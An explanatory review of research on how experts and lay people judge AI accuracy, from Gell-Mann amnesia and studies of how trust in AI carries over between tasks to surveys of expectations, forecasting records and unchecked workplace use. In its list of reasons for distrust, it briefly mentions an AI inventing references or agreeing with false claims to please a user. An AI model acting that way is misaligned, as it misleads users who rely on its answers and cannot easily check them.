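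Specialists also change their standards after seeing AI work. One dietitian added a requirement for a bulleted list of foods after reading the chatbots' answers. The list could be a good idea the dietitian hadn't thought of, or the answers may have made bullet points seem normal. If specialists increasingly learn from AI what a good answer looks like, their standards will become less independent of the systems they judge.

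Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. This suggests that its staff were not rejecting AI work out of habit, though their standard for a good chart may still be partly a matter of house style.

Lay people's standards can also be good measures of quality. Some lay participants in the nutrition study wanted food suggestions that fitted their budget. A dietitian can set the right amounts of protein and fibre, but the plan won't help someone who can't afford the food, and the dietitian may not know about the person's budget unless they mention it.

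## Do people carry a judgement formed in one field over to others?

People carry part of their opinion of an AI from one kind of task to another. In the most direct experiment so far, about a third of a difference in opinion carried over. Nobody seems to have tested the more popular idea that specialists notice an AI's errors in their own field, then forget about them when they ask about something else.

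### The Gell-Mann amnesia effect

The idea that people fail to carry a judgement over comes from a talk about the news media by the novelist Michael Crichton (2002). He described reading a newspaper article on a subject you know well (show business for him, physics for his acquaintance Murray Gell-Mann) and finding it full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed. You then turn to the foreign news and read it as if it were more reliable. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, and admitted that he used the physicist's name to make the effect, and himself, sound more important. He also told the audience that he would offer assertions without facts to support them.

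People now apply the anecdote to chatbots. In Nielsen's version, *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, an exasperated user opens a new chat and trusts the next answer. This fairly describes something many people recognise, but it isn't evidence of how often it happens.

For the effect to be real, specialists must find many errors in a publication's coverage of their own field, think less of that coverage, and then fail to apply that opinion to the rest of the publication. Research on newspapers supports the first condition. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl report that people who were sources for newspaper stories found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories they reviewed, 52% of the Italian ones and 48% of the American ones. The most common errors included misquotes and inaccurate headlines, according to Poynter (2012), a journalism institute. People can spot a misquote of their own words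 without expertise, so these figures may not show how a physicist would judge the science pages. In *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader reports that they don't find leading newspapers full of errors in their own field.

The same research found that errors were associated with lower credibility, though the link was weaker in Italy. So people who notice errors seem to trust the press less, which is some evidence against amnesia. But the research doesn't show how they read stories on other subjects.

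*An empirical examination of Wikipedia's credibility* (Chesney, 2006) came closer to testing this. Researchers who read Wikipedia articles in their own field found them more credible than non-experts did, although the experts found mistakes in 13% of the articles. The two groups did not differ in their opinion of Wikipedia as a whole, so the experts' better opinion of the articles didn't noticeably improve their opinion of the encyclopedia. That fits the idea that people keep such judgements separate, but the experts' impression was good, and Crichton was talking about bad ones.

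### One AI, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults did three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right in the next round.

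People who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with a 3.0-point higher opinion, or 4.3 points higher in a simpler analysis. So if one person left the grammar task believing the AI was right 30% of the time and another believed 60%, their expectations for the travel task would differ by about 9 to 13 points.

Temperament could explain part of this, because someone who generally trusts machines will give higher estimates for every task. The main analysis allowed for such differences, which may be why its figure is lower. When the researchers left people's stated opinions out of the calculation, the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's expectations for the next. Since the order of tasks was random, this suggests people carried over what they had seen.

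Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. This seems too strict. Someone who finds that an assistant gets most grammar questions wrong could reasonably expect less of it on other tasks. How much less depends on how strongly an AI's abilities are correlated, which participants had no way of knowing.

The experiment also differs from Crichton's story because participants saw the correct answer every time, so nobody could miss an error in any of the three tasks. A specialist outside their own field loses that advantage and may never see the evidence that would correct a mistaken first impression. Even with full feedback, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, requires.

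Bad impressions can also spread between systems. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. They also describe an experiment by Manoli and colleagues in which people who had seen one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. This effect was stronger for AI than for humans.

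### The human generalisation function

Whether an opinion carries over should depend on how similar two tasks seem. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this one question at a time. A person read a question, x, and estimated the chance that a language model, f, would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, x′, and could revise their estimate. The researchers write the revised estimate as b(x | x′, f) and call it the human generalisation function. The effect of seeing the other answer is

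Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where b(x | f) is the first estimate. If someone gives a model a 60% chance of answering a question about metabolism, then lowers this to 45% after it gets a chemistry question wrong, Δ is −15 points.

The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, Δ was zero, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the model had answered x′ correctly. People must therefore generalise in consistent ways, or BERT would have had little to learn.

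Some of these habits are sensible. BERT predicted that people would ignore a correct answer about a television sitcom when judging whether a model can do arithmetic. It also predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones (46% of the time, versus 32%). A wrong answer to an easy question about colour would lower people's expectations of the model on difficult chemistry, while a right answer would hardly affect them.

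Other generalisations failed. People who saw Llama-2, an open model from 2023, correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. It also solved one football puzzle about players swapping positions and failed another that was worded almost identically.

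These would have been good inferences about a person. In a smaller test on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues didn't tell participants whether answers came from people or AI. When participants were more confident that a person's next answer would be right, it was right more often. Their confidence was a less reliable guide to AI answers.

This finding may help explain an apparent conflict with the three-task experiment, where opinions carried over between very different tasks. Ten marked answers provide much more evidence about a model than one answer about a sitcom. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

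### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues measure a model's performance in use by counting only the questions that people choose to give it:

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

h(x | f) is the share of f's work that consists of question x, and t is 1 if the answer to x is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model raises t, but it can also lead people to use it for questions it can't answer, which changes h.

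Their example uses two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do calculus with several variables but, oddly, not with one. Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions, 30 on single-variable calculus and 10 on multivariable calculus. The user sees the weaker model fail at calculus and gives it only the arithmetic. They see the stronger one solve a multivariable problem and reasonably conclude that it can do the easier kind too:

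| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 70% |

The stronger model gets every question right that the weaker one does, and ten more, but its accuracy in use is lower. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm an error does. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses c points, the weaker model scores 60 and the stronger one scores 70 − 30c, so the stronger one is worse if c is more than a third. A mathematician would notice the bad calculus and stop using the model for it, but a user who can't check the answers would not.

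Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in eight real models. They used BERT to estimate people's beliefs and scored how well those beliefs matched what each model could do. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst (0.379) when errors counted so heavily that a user would want to be 99% sure before using the model.

The second result is weaker than it sounds. The eight models scored almost the same in that condition, where the best score was 0.392. With errors weighted so heavily, the score mainly measures how much people doubt a model's answers to the questions it gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. A model that made far fewer mistakes could score slightly worse and still do less harm. The example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but these scores aren't evidence that GPT-4 did worse than the other models in practice.

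### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that these misjudgements arise because people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. They call this human projection. If the expectation were correct, an AI's failure on an easy question would be strong evidence of low ability, as it is for a person.

Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to GPT-3.5. The people got 67% right and the model 82%. The model was no more likely to fail on problems that people found hard. Other participants then predicted how a person or the AI would do. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, these participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for the AI. They therefore gave human difficulty about half as much weight for the AI as for a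 person, though here they should have given it none for the AI. They also lost more confidence in the AI when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

The mistake can persist after a lot of experience. In another experiment, people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard problems right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to use humans for the easy ones and the AI for the hard ones, which would give about 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only humans.

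When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants used it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and 73% made the best choice, compared with 55% in the first group. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that making an AI seem human encourages people to judge it as they would a person.

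Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents mistakes by a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. Every answer they showed was useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, explaining where to install it is a more understandable mistake than recommending baby food. Of the parents who saw the less understandable mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Few parents in either group used it afterwards (1.3% and 3.3%). Overall, 95% of the chatbot's answers were helpful, according to an episode of the podcast Colloquy in which Raux explains the results.

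This could affect specialists and lay people differently, though the experiments did not compare them. Specialists know which questions in their field are basic. A pharmacist who sees a chatbot get a basic dose wrong may conclude that it can't be trusted with anything harder, while a patient wouldn't know that the question was basic. The pharmacist wouldn't know which questions about contract law are basic, so they might forgive an equally basic mistake there, which would look like amnesia even if they remembered the first mistake.

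### Expecting AI to share one's preferences

People also misjudge AI on questions with no right answer, such as how much risk to take with money. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made economic choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for coming close. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the AI to choose much as they had.

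He and colleagues describe these two tendencies with one formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI's bias

The AI's bias is the difference between its choice and the average human choice. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose people would invest £50 on average, the AI £70, and a cautious user £30. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the user expects the AI to invest £52.

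One consequence is that improving an AI can harm its users. Suppose a user loses 10 in time and effort by making a decision alone, and loses the square of the AI's error by delegating it. The error is how far the AI's choice is from the one the user wants. A user with average preferences notices only half of the AI's bias. If the AI is off by 8, the user thinks it is off by 4, expects to lose 16 by delegating, and decides alone, losing 10. If developers reduce the error to 6, the user thinks it is 3, expects to lose 9, and delegates, but loses 36.

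Experience with AI did not make people better at predicting AI's choices, nor did it clearly reduce their tendency to expect it to choose as they would. Their tendency to expect the same of other people was about as strong, but they predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

### What has changed since these experiments

The models in these studies are several generations old, and current ones would probably solve nearly all of the school mathematics problems. He and colleagues expect that newer models may also make choices closer to those people predict. But they think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto AI, since a cautious user and a bold one can't both be right about the same AI choice.

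AI abilities also remain uneven in ways that are hard to predict. Epoch AI tested two current models with nearly equal benchmark results on real tasks from its own work, and their scores differed by 17 points. A person who had seen only the benchmark results or only the task results would have been wrong about how the models compared on the other.

More recent studies also find that users apply old opinions to new tools. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser for the first time. The students relied on what they already believed about other chatbots and internet search, and had conflicting ideas about how to write a good prompt. When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording. People who blame their wording have little reason to think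 less of the AI, so noticing an error may not change what they expect from it next time.

### Guarding one's own field

*Evaluating Machine Expertise* (Chen and Leitch, 2025) draws on surveys and long interviews conducted in 2024 with 14 graduate students in human-computer interaction about how they used language models. Most were willing to delegate work outside the field they identified with but protected the work inside it. Those who saw themselves as managers let AI write code but kept the conceptual work for themselves. Designers kept the creative work, and programmers wanted to know that they could solve a coding problem alone before asking for help.

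The reasons the students gave had little to do with accuracy, although the pattern looks like Crichton's effect. One designer wanted to call creative work their own and didn't particularly want to become good at coding. A programmer called the wish to work alone first "kind of an ego thing". People can keep AI out of their field because they enjoy the work or want the credit, without thinking that AI does it badly.

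The students' trust depended more on whether they could check the result. One trusted Claude with code, because the code either worked or didn't, but not with difficult academic texts. Similarly, in interviews for *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), users said they distrusted AI when it gave them information they didn't already know, which is the opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia. One said it always acts as if it knows everything. But both studies report what people said about themselves, and many people who say they distrust AI still accept its answers when they are busy.

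### Is it irrational to trust AI more outside one's field?

Crichton thought amnesia was the only possible explanation for why people notice errors in newspaper stories about their own field and then trust the other stories, but a reader who forgets nothing could do the same. In the simple model of perceived accuracy, an AI seems more accurate to someone who misses more of its errors. Specialists miss more errors outside their own field, so an AI that is equally accurate in every field would seem more accurate outside theirs.

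That reader would still be making a mistake, because seeing no errors is weak evidence that an answer is right in a subject where you wouldn't recognise them. Suppose someone thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reads it and sees nothing wrong. In their own field, where they catch 70% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, that chance rises to 83% by Bayes' rule. In a field where they catch 10% of wrong answers and reject 2% of right ones, it rises only to 62%.

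There are better reasons to trust an AI more outside one's field:

- **The specialist's own field is obscure.** An AI has probably seen far more text about common medicines than about medieval land records. A historian who finds it unreliable on the records may be right to expect more from it on the medicines.
- **The specialist asks harder questions at work.** A tax lawyer may bring it disputes that divide the courts, then ask how long to boil an egg.
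- **The other answers are easier to check.** A designer can run a program without being able to write one.
- **The errors were matters of professional convention.** A dietitian who objects to an AI's wording has learned little about its knowledge of history.

Other reasons don't justify the extra trust:

- **The answer is clear and contains no obvious mistakes.** A wrong answer in an unfamiliar subject usually looks like this too.
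- **The error has a cause that applies everywhere.** If an AI invents a reference in one subject or agrees with a false claim to please the user, it could do the same in another.
- **The other question is just as specialised.** An engineer who finds an AI weak on the details of turbines has no reason to expect it to be stronger on the details of pensions.

Carrying an opinion over from one subject to another makes more sense with an AI than with a newspaper. Different journalists write the science and foreign pages, and most of the American and Swiss sources in the newspaper research blamed errors on the journalist's poor understanding of the subject. A reader could distrust one reporter and believe another. A chatbot usually uses the same model for both subjects, although the model may be much better on one than the other.

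It can also be reasonable to rely on an AI more in an unfamiliar field while believing that it is less accurate there. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time about heart disease and 75% of the time about leases, while a cardiologist working alone is right 95% of the time about heart disease and 40% of the time about leases. The cardiologist should usually trust their own judgement about the heart and follow the AI on the lease. Participants in the three-task experiment seemed to weigh the AI's ability against their own, since they delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves.

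## How do these differences affect what people expect and fear from AI?

People who build or study AI generally expect more from it than the public does, and AI researchers worry less about what it will do to jobs. Surveys can't show that expertise causes either difference, because these people also differ from the public in their jobs, interests and access to AI. Experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI. A pioneer of AI expected radiologists to disappear within a few years. A month before AI helped solve a famous problem, a leading mathematician expected it to remain unsolved until about 2050.

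### From noticing errors to fearing AI

We might expect, by reasoning alone, that people's fears depend on how many AI errors they notice. Someone who notices few errors will think AI is very capable, so they may be more afraid of losing their job to it or of misuse, such as criminals using it to write convincing messages, but they have less reason to fear bad advice. Someone who notices many errors may worry about bad advice but doubt that AI will cure diseases, replace workers or escape human control.

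In the simple model of perceived accuracy, when an AI is right 90% of the time, the hypothetical specialist thinks 115 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the lay person thinks 28 are. If fear of bad advice were proportional to these figures, the specialist would be about four times as worried.

People who think AI makes many mistakes can still fear it. A fraudster who sends a million messages needs only a few to work, and an employer may replace staff with an AI that does the job worse but costs less. Someone who sees many errors today may also expect the next model to make far fewer.

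### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

The AI company Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the American public in August 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report large differences. 박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research, gives further details, including the averages in the third row:

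| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

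The gap in expectations seems to come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. It can't come mainly from the public noticing more or fewer errors in today's systems, because the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers asked the questions. The 10,980 members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out, and counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The 1,334 staff had no such option, though they could skip a question. The public sample also came from an opt-in online panel, so it probably missed adults who rarely use the internet.

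Anthropic's staff differ from the public in more than knowledge. They have a stake in AI's success because their employer depends on it, and people who expect AI to transform the world are probably more likely to apply to work there. They also have unusual access to AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Few members of the public have seen AI used like this.

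The two groups were also making forecasts about different jobs, so a programmer who expects AI to do 80% of their work and a nurse who expects it to do 10% could both be right. Workers know their own jobs better than AI researchers do, so their low estimates may reflect duties that outsiders overlook. The workers may also not know how quickly AI is improving.

Anthropic's researchers put each person's answers into an economic model to compare the overall effect of these beliefs. Answers from the median member of the public implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, while those from the median staff member implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. People can be wrong about this even when they know the work well. METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

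One result does support the idea that people who think AI is more capable fear job loss more. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about equally strong in both groups. But Sacher and colleagues surveyed everyone at a single point in time, so this is only a correlation. People who are pessimistic about the future might give pessimistic answers to both questions. The survey also didn't test whether people could recognise an AI's errors, so it can't connect these fears to expertise.

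Expectations can also change quickly. When the polling company asked 7,613 other American adults the same questions in late September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in the earlier poll.

### Do people who expect more from AI fear it more?

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Pew surveyed both groups in 2024:

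| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
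| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public worries much more about jobs than insiders do and slightly less about inaccurate information, as the reasoning about errors would suggest. But by that reasoning, people who notice few errors fear for their jobs because they think AI is very capable, and in the Anthropic survey the public expected less of AI than insiders did. People with modest expectations and strong fears don't fit either of the two patterns.

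One reason may be that many of the public's fears have little to do with accuracy. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, describes fears that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can control it. An AI that never makes a mistake could still weaken those abilities and be impossible to control. People can also expect AI to succeed and still expect to lose out. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that Americans polled in October expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs.

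Pew's experts also disagreed among themselves in ways that knowledge of AI doesn't easily explain. About 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts and 17% of the public. Experts at universities were more likely than those at private companies to have little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly (60% versus 39%), so where people work and what they have to gain may shape their hopes as much as what they know.

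The experts Pew surveyed specialized in AI rather than in the jobs they were forecasting, such as truck driving or teaching. Pew's comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether domain expertise makes people more or less afraid of AI. Its expert sample also represents only those who replied.

Public attitudes toward AI have hardly changed since Pew's 2024 figures. In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 51% and 11% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

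Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 64% said they feared that AI would eliminate jobs. This worry increased with education, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Education is another rough measure of knowledge, so we would expect the opposite if knowing less made people more afraid for jobs. Educated people may worry more because they often do office work, which AI can do more easily than plumbing.

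The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the institute in June 2026, gives the panel's forecasts of when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median AI expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters were also the most hopeful, with 69.8% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of AI experts and 42.0% of the public.

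The people with the most expertise in AI didn't have the highest expectations. Superforecasters may have been quicker to assume a recent trend would continue, or less aware of technical obstacles.

AI experts don't share one view of the longer term either. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates are much later than Anthropic's staff might suggest, but it is much easier for AI to do 80% of a staff member's job than to outperform strong professionals in all these occupations.

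### Mathematicians forecasting mathematics

Mathematicians have recently seen their predictions about their own field tested faster than almost anyone expected. In February 2026, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as saying that "mathematics is actually quite 'safe'". He had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blogger didn't disagree but warned that this could change quickly, because a few months earlier they would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem, and it had since done so.

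On 6 October, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a month earlier the Fields medallist Terence Tao had estimated that humans and AI would solve it together around 2050.

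djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the six months to early December. There were 32, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Hairer could still argue that solving problems is different from having new ideas, but the speed of this progress makes it hard to call mathematics safe.

Expertise also made some of the results more impressive. Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called them "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. A lay person could have learned that the problems were solved, but could not have seen that the solutions used Sauer's technique in surprising places.

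OpenAI gave the same model about 4,000 problems, and it produced no listed result on roughly nine in ten. Another mathematician who works on one of those problems could have seen the model fail, and might reasonably think it less capable than Sauer does.

Younger mathematicians were already worried. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Woodruff (2026) and two fellow graduate students at MIT collected anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. About 70% of the 268 respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and none could have known about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

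Their pessimism has held up better than Hairer's reassurance, but it can't be tested as a forecast in the way his can. The question was about their careers, and a person might leave mathematics over funding or a dislike of working with AI. According to DeepTech, more than half of those who used AI for research said they didn't enjoy it, though over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. The count of 32 problems also includes some solved before the survey, so respondents were partly reacting to progress they had already seen.

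People who think highly of AI can still expect their profession to survive. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) accept that AI can produce a decent result within an hour, but argue that mathematicians will still be needed to understand, judge and explain its results. They also argue that universities should stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. Even if they are right, a young mathematician who has trained mainly to prove theorems could struggle to find a job.

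### Scoring the forecasts

The predictions people remember are a biased sample, because a famous mathematician who was badly wrong makes a better story than one who was roughly right. A fairer test would collect forecasts from many specialists in advance and score all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel collects forecasts this way, but mostly from AI experts and superforecasters rather than specialists in fields that AI may change.

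In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median AI expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 60% forecast for an event that happened scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

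The experts were right to think a proof within 15 years more likely than not, but they apparently expected a much longer wait. If the chance was the same each year, a 60% total implies about 6% a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)), and the proof came about a year after the paper. Experts who expected the chance to grow as AI improved must have thought an early solution even less likely.

The panel's short-term forecasts were also too cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The best result when the survey opened was 1 hour and 30 minutes. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, just 18 minutes short of the forecast with more than seven months left in the year. These examples suggest that AI experts can underestimate AI too,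 but they don't show whether mathematicians would have done better or worse on the same questions.

### AI experts forecasting other people's work

Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, made a well-known mistake in the other direction. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, in *Fool's Expertise* (2026), paraphrases him as predicting in 2016 that radiology would cease to exist by 2021 and saying that nobody else should train as a radiologist, but radiologists are still working.

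Cantrill argues that Hinton was wrong because he didn't know what radiologists do. They do much more than interpret images, so software that reads images faster gives them more time for the rest of their work. The Swedish mammography trial fits this account, since AI gave radiologists less to read but didn't remove the need for them. Hinton's expertise covered what software can do, but predicting what will happen to a job requires different knowledge.

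A similar disagreement has arisen inside Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that the economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, although the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of large job losses. They could both be right, since Amodei was talking about the future. But McCrory's evidence shows that AI can become much more capable without an obvious early effect on employment.

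AI experts don't always expect more automation than the public does. In Pew's survey, 62% of experts and 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, but the public was more likely to expect losses among teachers, musicians and doctors. Experts may have learned from the radiology prediction, or may know more about self-driving vehicles than about schools. The survey asked about the next 20 years, so it is too early to say who was right.

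Cantrill extends his argument to warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. He says such a disaster would depend on a chain of events in several fields, and that understanding AI doesn't qualify someone to judge the rest of the chain. In his view, someone worried about an AI-designed virus should ask experts in making viruses. He recommends a study of extinction risk for which RAND consulted specialists in nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and risk analysis, and deliberately left out AI experts. He thinks it deserves considerably more weight than AI companies' forecasts.

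But the RAND researchers left out AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop. They asked what an AI would need to be able to do to cause extinction, not how likely it was to gain those abilities. Both matter:

chance of disaster = chance that AI gains the abilities × chance that it then causes the disaster

Domain specialists know more about the second probability, but they can badly underestimate the first. Hairer did, and so did many of the law professors who were surprised by AI's answers about contracts. One failed prediction about radiology doesn't show that specialists generally forecast AI better than AI researchers do.

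Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of gaining the abilities and that, if it does, the chance of a disaster is 5%. The overall risk is then 2.5%. A biologist who gets the 5% right but gives AI only a 2% chance of gaining the abilities would put the overall risk at 0.1%. An AI researcher who gets the 50% right but thinks the abilities would lead to disaster 60% of the time would put it at 30%. To get close to 2.5%, someone would have to take the estimate of AI's abilities from the AI researcher and the estimate of whether they would lead to disaster from the biologist.

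## What goes wrong when checking AI is left to whoever uses it?

Workplaces that use an AI often rely on whichever staff happen to use it to judge it. If nobody else checks its work, managers can't tell a reliable AI from one whose errors go unnoticed, because both produce few complaints. This informal oversight, which has no assigned role, standard or record, makes an AI look best where its users know least about the subject. Specialists' complaints can also make a useful AI look worse than the alternative.

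### How informal checking works

In the survey of scientists who write code, O'Brien and colleagues found that the person who wrote the prompt usually also ran the code and decided whether it was acceptable. The few who asked someone else tended to ask whoever was nearby, such as a professor or labmate. One respondent read less of the code and relied more on running it as a project became longer and more complicated, when errors were probably hardest to find.

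Other users were careful. One made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out, then ran the AI's code on them. But a colleague who received code from that user and a less careful one would not know which of them had tested it properly.

In *When AI Output Becomes “Good Enough”*, Bo Hyun Hong describes a similar problem among university students. In interviews, some said they verified AI answers, while others accepted anything that seemed good enough for the task. They tended to check more when writing something complex or doing research than when summarising or coding. Two students could therefore hand in equally polished work after very different amounts of checking. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common each habit is.

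Light checking is often sensible for minor tasks, such as writing a lunch invitation, but it is a poor basis for deciding how far to trust the AI with more important work.

### How five complaints become 99.5% accuracy

Suppose office staff ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about employment law, and it gets 50 wrong. They are not lawyers, so they notice only five of the errors. They report all five and never report a correct answer as wrong. The manager receives five complaints and concludes that the chatbot is 99.5% accurate. Its accuracy is actually 95%, and staff have acted on up to 45 wrong answers without knowing it.

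The number of complaints depends on the users as well as the AI:

complaints = answers × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those reported

If the staff become busier and notice only 5% of errors, complaints will halve and the chatbot will seem to have improved. The same thing happens if people stop reporting errors because nobody responded to the last report.

Comparing departments can be even more misleading. If the company's lawyers asked the same 1,000 questions and noticed 60% of the errors, they would make 30 complaints. The manager might think the chatbot works six times better for the other staff, even though those staff miss 45 errors and the lawyers miss only 20. If the manager then expanded its use wherever complaints were fewest, it would go to the people least able to check it.

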